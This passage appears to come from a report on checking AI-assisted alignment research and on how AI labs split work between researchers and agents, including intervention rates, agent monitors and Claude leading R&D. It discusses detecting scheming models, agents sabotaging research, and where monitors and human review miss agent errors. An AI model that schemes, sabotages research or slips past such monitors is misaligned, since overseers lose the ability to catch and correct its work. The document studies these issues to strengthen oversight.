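Now suppose all ten tests depend on the same theory of how such models work, and that the theory has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes as easily as an honest one. Overall, a scheming model is therefore about a tenth as likely as an honest one to pass every test. The odds that the model is honest are only 10 to 1, which leaves a 9% chance that it is scheming. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave that chance at 9%.

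A reviewer could read every paper and find no mistake, because each reports its test accurately and the mistake is in combining their results as if they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, even if none of them is sabotaging the work, because copies of a model share their training and therefore their blind spots. Human reviewers share biases too. Some dependencies appear only among three or more papers, not between any two.

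Using only a few key papers would make the combination simpler, but people would then have to trust whoever picked them. Splitting the assessment into subtasks doesn't remove the difficulty either. Methods such as debate and amplification rely on a person being able to judge each part correctly and on the parts being easy to recombine. Here the answers to the parts are hard to recombine because they are probabilities that depend on one another.

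In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like this before they do lasting harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on that, since a laboratory might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. This is less worrying for the sycophancy team, which can retrain its model next week if the result turns out to be wrong. The argument is also theoretical, and nobody has yet measured how strongly real research errors are correlated.

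### Replication, planted errors and rules set in advance

Having someone else repeat the work can expose a shared flaw if they do it independently. A second person who wrote their own false statements would expose the problem in the sycophancy team's result, whereas anyone who reran the team's code on the same data would get roughly 12% again. For the ten papers, one more passed test of the same strength that didn't depend on their shared theory would cut the chance of scheming from 9% to about 3%, which ten more tests that relied on that theory couldn't do.

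Another reply is to measure how well reviewers find errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with its own AI assistance. *DiscoveryAgent* describes an automated version that introduces eight types of error into 25 of the 50 claims from a report and asks an AI auditor to find the corrupted claims.

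Planted errors also give an estimate of how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%. If they also find seven real errors, there were probably about ten, so about three remain. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

The estimate also assumes that the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents may make mistakes no person would think of planting. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about fatigue, planting errors also gives reviewers a reason to keep looking, because they regularly find something.

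The third reply is to write down the rules before the experiment starts. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a fresh run revealed that a published paper stated one setting while its code used another. The researchers had no rule agreed in advance for this discrepancy, so they could only call the case inconclusive.

Waks and Glocker propose a "study contract" that a person approves beforehand. It fixes the question, the data, the comparisons and a list of every planned run. If the plan has 24 runs and four crash, the report must account for all 24. Otherwise, the 20 completed runs can look like the whole experiment, and their average will be too favourable if the worst settings caused the crashes. A simple program that compared the contracts with the finished work found all eight planted faults, including the two that the AI judges had mostly missed. However, the program had the exact rule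 for each fault, so its comparison with the judges wasn't fair.

Researchers often need to change their plans, as those on the jailbreak project did when their detector failed. Waks and Glocker would therefore fix the rules for changing the plan, but not the plan itself. An agent could vary the settings on an approved list and stop under agreed conditions. Anything else would need new approval or count as exploratory, which would support only a weaker claim. They have built only part of this system so far.

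The sycophancy team's contract could require that no statement in the test set appear in the training data in any wording. An agent would have to record which statement each example came from, and a short program could then check the split before training began.

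## How AI laboratories divide the work between people and agents

Researchers at the largest AI laboratories now spend much of the day directing agents. Suppose a researcher studying sycophancy gives four agents a goal each. One rewrites a set of polite corrections in a different style, one looks for the cause of a drop in accuracy, one repeats a baseline with new seeds, and one monitors a long training run for crashes. While reading the results as they arrive, the researcher notices that the debugging agent is using last month's questions, tells it to switch files, and goes back to reading.

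The researcher has chosen the goals but not the subtasks, and no agent stops for approval. This differs from a plan with scheduled checks in several ways:

| | Planned subtasks with checkpoints | Steering several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides where a piece of work ends | A person, beforehand | Mostly the agent, as it goes |
| What prompts a check | The end of a piece | Something that looks wrong |
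| What an agent does while nobody is looking | Waits | Carries on |
| Which mistakes get through | Those the reviewer can't recognise | Those, and any in work that nobody looked at |

Meta's A-MLE, which has reviews between stages, is closer to the first arrangement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published data mostly describe the second.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). The total includes subagents, which are agents that other agents launch. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

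The figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full workday to it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the figure as three days of research output, but OpenAI didn't measure output this way.

A researcher who spent the whole day watching an average share of the agents could give about 19 minutes of attention to each hour of an agent's work. The heaviest users must have much less time per agent. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computation a day at public prices, while a tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000.

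To see what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them.

In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring, which both include a lot of debugging. High-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This measure understates planning, because an instruction like "Stop this run and halve the learning rate" takes about ten tokens, while the code that follows may take thousands. But the low share fits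 OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities, judge results and decide what to scale up.

Researchers also asked one another for less help with debugging. Several teams that held office hours for broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main help channels fell too, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

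At office hours, the researcher has to explain the experiment to a specialist who knows only the cluster. An agent that has been running the experiment already has the logs, which may be one reason this work moved to agents so readily. Fewer questions at office hours don't prove that the agents' answers are right, though, because researchers have no reason to ask about a failure they haven't noticed.

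### Interventions in longer tasks

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention.

The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed many fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a surprising result implies, so the figures best describe work with a clear outcome. The graph of success rates also omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The records cover most but not all use of agents. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

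We can use the intervention figure to estimate how often scheduled reviews would make sense. Suppose a typical task in this group takes a person six hours, half of the tasks have at least one intervention, and interventions come at a constant rate. That rate is then ln 2 / 6, or about 0.12 per hour of human work. If every intervention corrected one mistake and there were no other mistakes, the earlier formula for the best interval, with 15-minute reviews, gives

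√(2 × 0.25 / 0.12) ≈ 2 hours.

A six-hour task would therefore have two reviews along the way and one at the end. The true error rate could be lower, because people also step in when they change their minds, or higher, because some mistakes go unnoticed.

Interventions can't replace those reviews, because people intervene only when they notice a problem. A successful task without an intervention may have gone well throughout, or it may contain a mistake that both the researcher and the classifier missed. A laboratory could tell these cases apart by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of such tasks.

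### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude must make the training code for a small model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats, which makes this a small experiment loop with a preset goal and metric. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

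Claude has also debugged problems on the company's own cluster. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Waiting two hours for approval after every test would have erased most of the time saved. However, a failure that didn't crash the jobs might have taken much longer to find.

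Anthropic tested Claude's judgement with 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It gave Claude models only the work before the detour and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was told how the session ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's proposal better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

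The person had chosen badly at these moments, which left plenty of room for improvement. At another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. A model with success rates of 64% and 20% would beat people overall only if detours made up more than two-thirds of all decisions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the judge had to guess their results. The test suggests that Claude could be useful when a researcher is stuck, but researchers don't always know when they are on a detour.

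### Review as the bottleneck

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude had written most of it. Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall speed.

Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent a fifth of the day reviewing code. At the same speed, the engineer could review at most five times as much code by doing nothing else. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that people were reviewing faster, reviewing less of the code or leaving some of the review to software. Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective analysis, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

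Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that writing eight times as much code does not necessarily produce eight times as much research, because other work can be the bottleneck. That other work includes keeping up with the agents. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Someone who has lost track of the work in this way will struggle to step in usefully.

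### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. This is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two are how well people and software oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

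The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5. These are the top three levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the output |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

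Level 3 is much closer than level 4 to the proposal for short, human-checked subtasks, because a person still divides and recombines the work. At level 4, the agent does most of this, although a person can check the final output.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the details of the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude instance assigned the level. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Claude led 26% of the work, which leaves about two-thirds at level 3.

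In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. If the measurements are right, Anthropic stopped closely directing a quarter of its research and development within six months. But Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is unclear. Two-thirds of the work fell just below that line, so a slightly more generous judge could raise the 26% considerably.

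Software does most of the routine checking of agents' actions. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that a live monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further inspection, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. The live monitor looks for dangerous actions, so it would probably not stop an agent that compared its results with the wrong baseline.

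### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is a much larger study and covers users outside the laboratories. It used AI classifiers to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions involving about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

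A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the person wrote a prompt and Claude then took around ten actions. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

People who knew more about the task got Claude to do more work per prompt. Claude took about five actions per prompt in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's. Part of this gap comes from differences in the work itself. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, the researchers found 9% more actions for each step up a five-point scale of expertise. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

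Experts also did better when a session ran into trouble. They reached a success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of them without producing any code, while everyone else did so in 5 to 7%. People who know the subject can apparently let the agent work for longer and are also better at recovering when something goes wrong. But the classifier judged expertise partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so the rating may partly reflect how the session went.

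Over the seven months, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Each session received only one label, so if an agent built a program and fixed ten of its own mistakes, the session counted as building. People may have had fewer bugs to fix, or some of the debugging may have moved into longer tasks, where agents did it without being asked.

### Which tasks people hand over

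People choose which tasks to delegate, so agents' success rate on delegated tasks can be higher than it would be across all research work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks, 60 of which are easy to specify and check. Agents succeed on 90% of those and on 40% of the rest. If staff delegate 50 of the easy tasks and five of the others, the agents succeed on 47 of 55, or 85%. They would succeed on 70% if they attempted all 100 tasks.

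Some evidence of this kind of selection comes from Anthropic, which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Many of those interviewed gave Claude tasks that were easy to verify, unimportant or boring.

People's habits may have changed since then. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study in which three independent research groups examined about 250,000 conversations. People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations. But these were general users, and a consequential task can still be easy to specify and check.

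Selection also limits what we can learn from laboratories' data about splitting work. If researchers keep the entangled problems and delegate the self-contained ones, the data will make research look easier to divide than it is. They may also do the opposite and delegate large, messy jobs because specifying the pieces would take too long, as in the case of the crashing jobs that Claude handled successfully.

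### Whether interventions are becoming rarer

A falling intervention rate would mean that agents need less steering only if the tasks being compared are similar in length and difficulty. In a hypothetical example, people intervene in 30% of two-hour tasks and 60% of six-hour tasks in January, and two-hour tasks make up 80% of the total. The overall rate is 36%. By July, the rates have fallen to 25% and 50%, but two-hour tasks make up only 40% of the total. The overall rate has risen to 40%, even though agents need less help with tasks of both lengths.

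Anthropic's evidence suggests a real fall in how often people intervene in Claude's work. *When AI builds itself* reports that staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the most complex and open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The 2025 staff study, *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, found an earlier fall in human turns per task, from 6.2 to 4.1, while the tasks became more complex.

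These figures group tasks by difficulty, so they don't show what happened to tasks of a fixed length. OpenAI groups tasks by length, but its "more than half" figure combines six months of data, so it can't show a trend. The two companies also define success differently. A six-hour task that ended well after one correction could count as a success at OpenAI, but Anthropic counts only sessions in which Claude needed no corrections.

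People may also intervene less for reasons unrelated to how well the agents work. They may have learned to write clearer requests, or come to trust the agents more. Someone who now watches four agents instead of one is also less likely to notice when one goes wrong. Random audits would help here too, because they would show whether mistakes had also become rarer.

### Evidence from outside the companies

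OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to measure and publish, and often used their own models as judges. Staff surveys have problems too. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from people about their own use of AI.

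In earlier, independent interviews for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers described their work and predicted how AI would change it. They considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected near-term automation to focus on coding. OpenAI's and Anthropic's data broadly match that prediction, though agents now do far more of the surrounding work of running and analysing experiments.

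METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at a laboratory so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

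This makes it much harder to dismiss the companies' figures as publicity. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also measured the pace of progress, which can rise whether people steer agents loosely or check every step.

Epoch AI tested six models as agents on its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and reports in *Our latest work* that none met the standard it expects of employees. This is compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because a person still corrects and approves the work that Claude leads. An agent can do most of a task and still need that person to bring the result up to standard.
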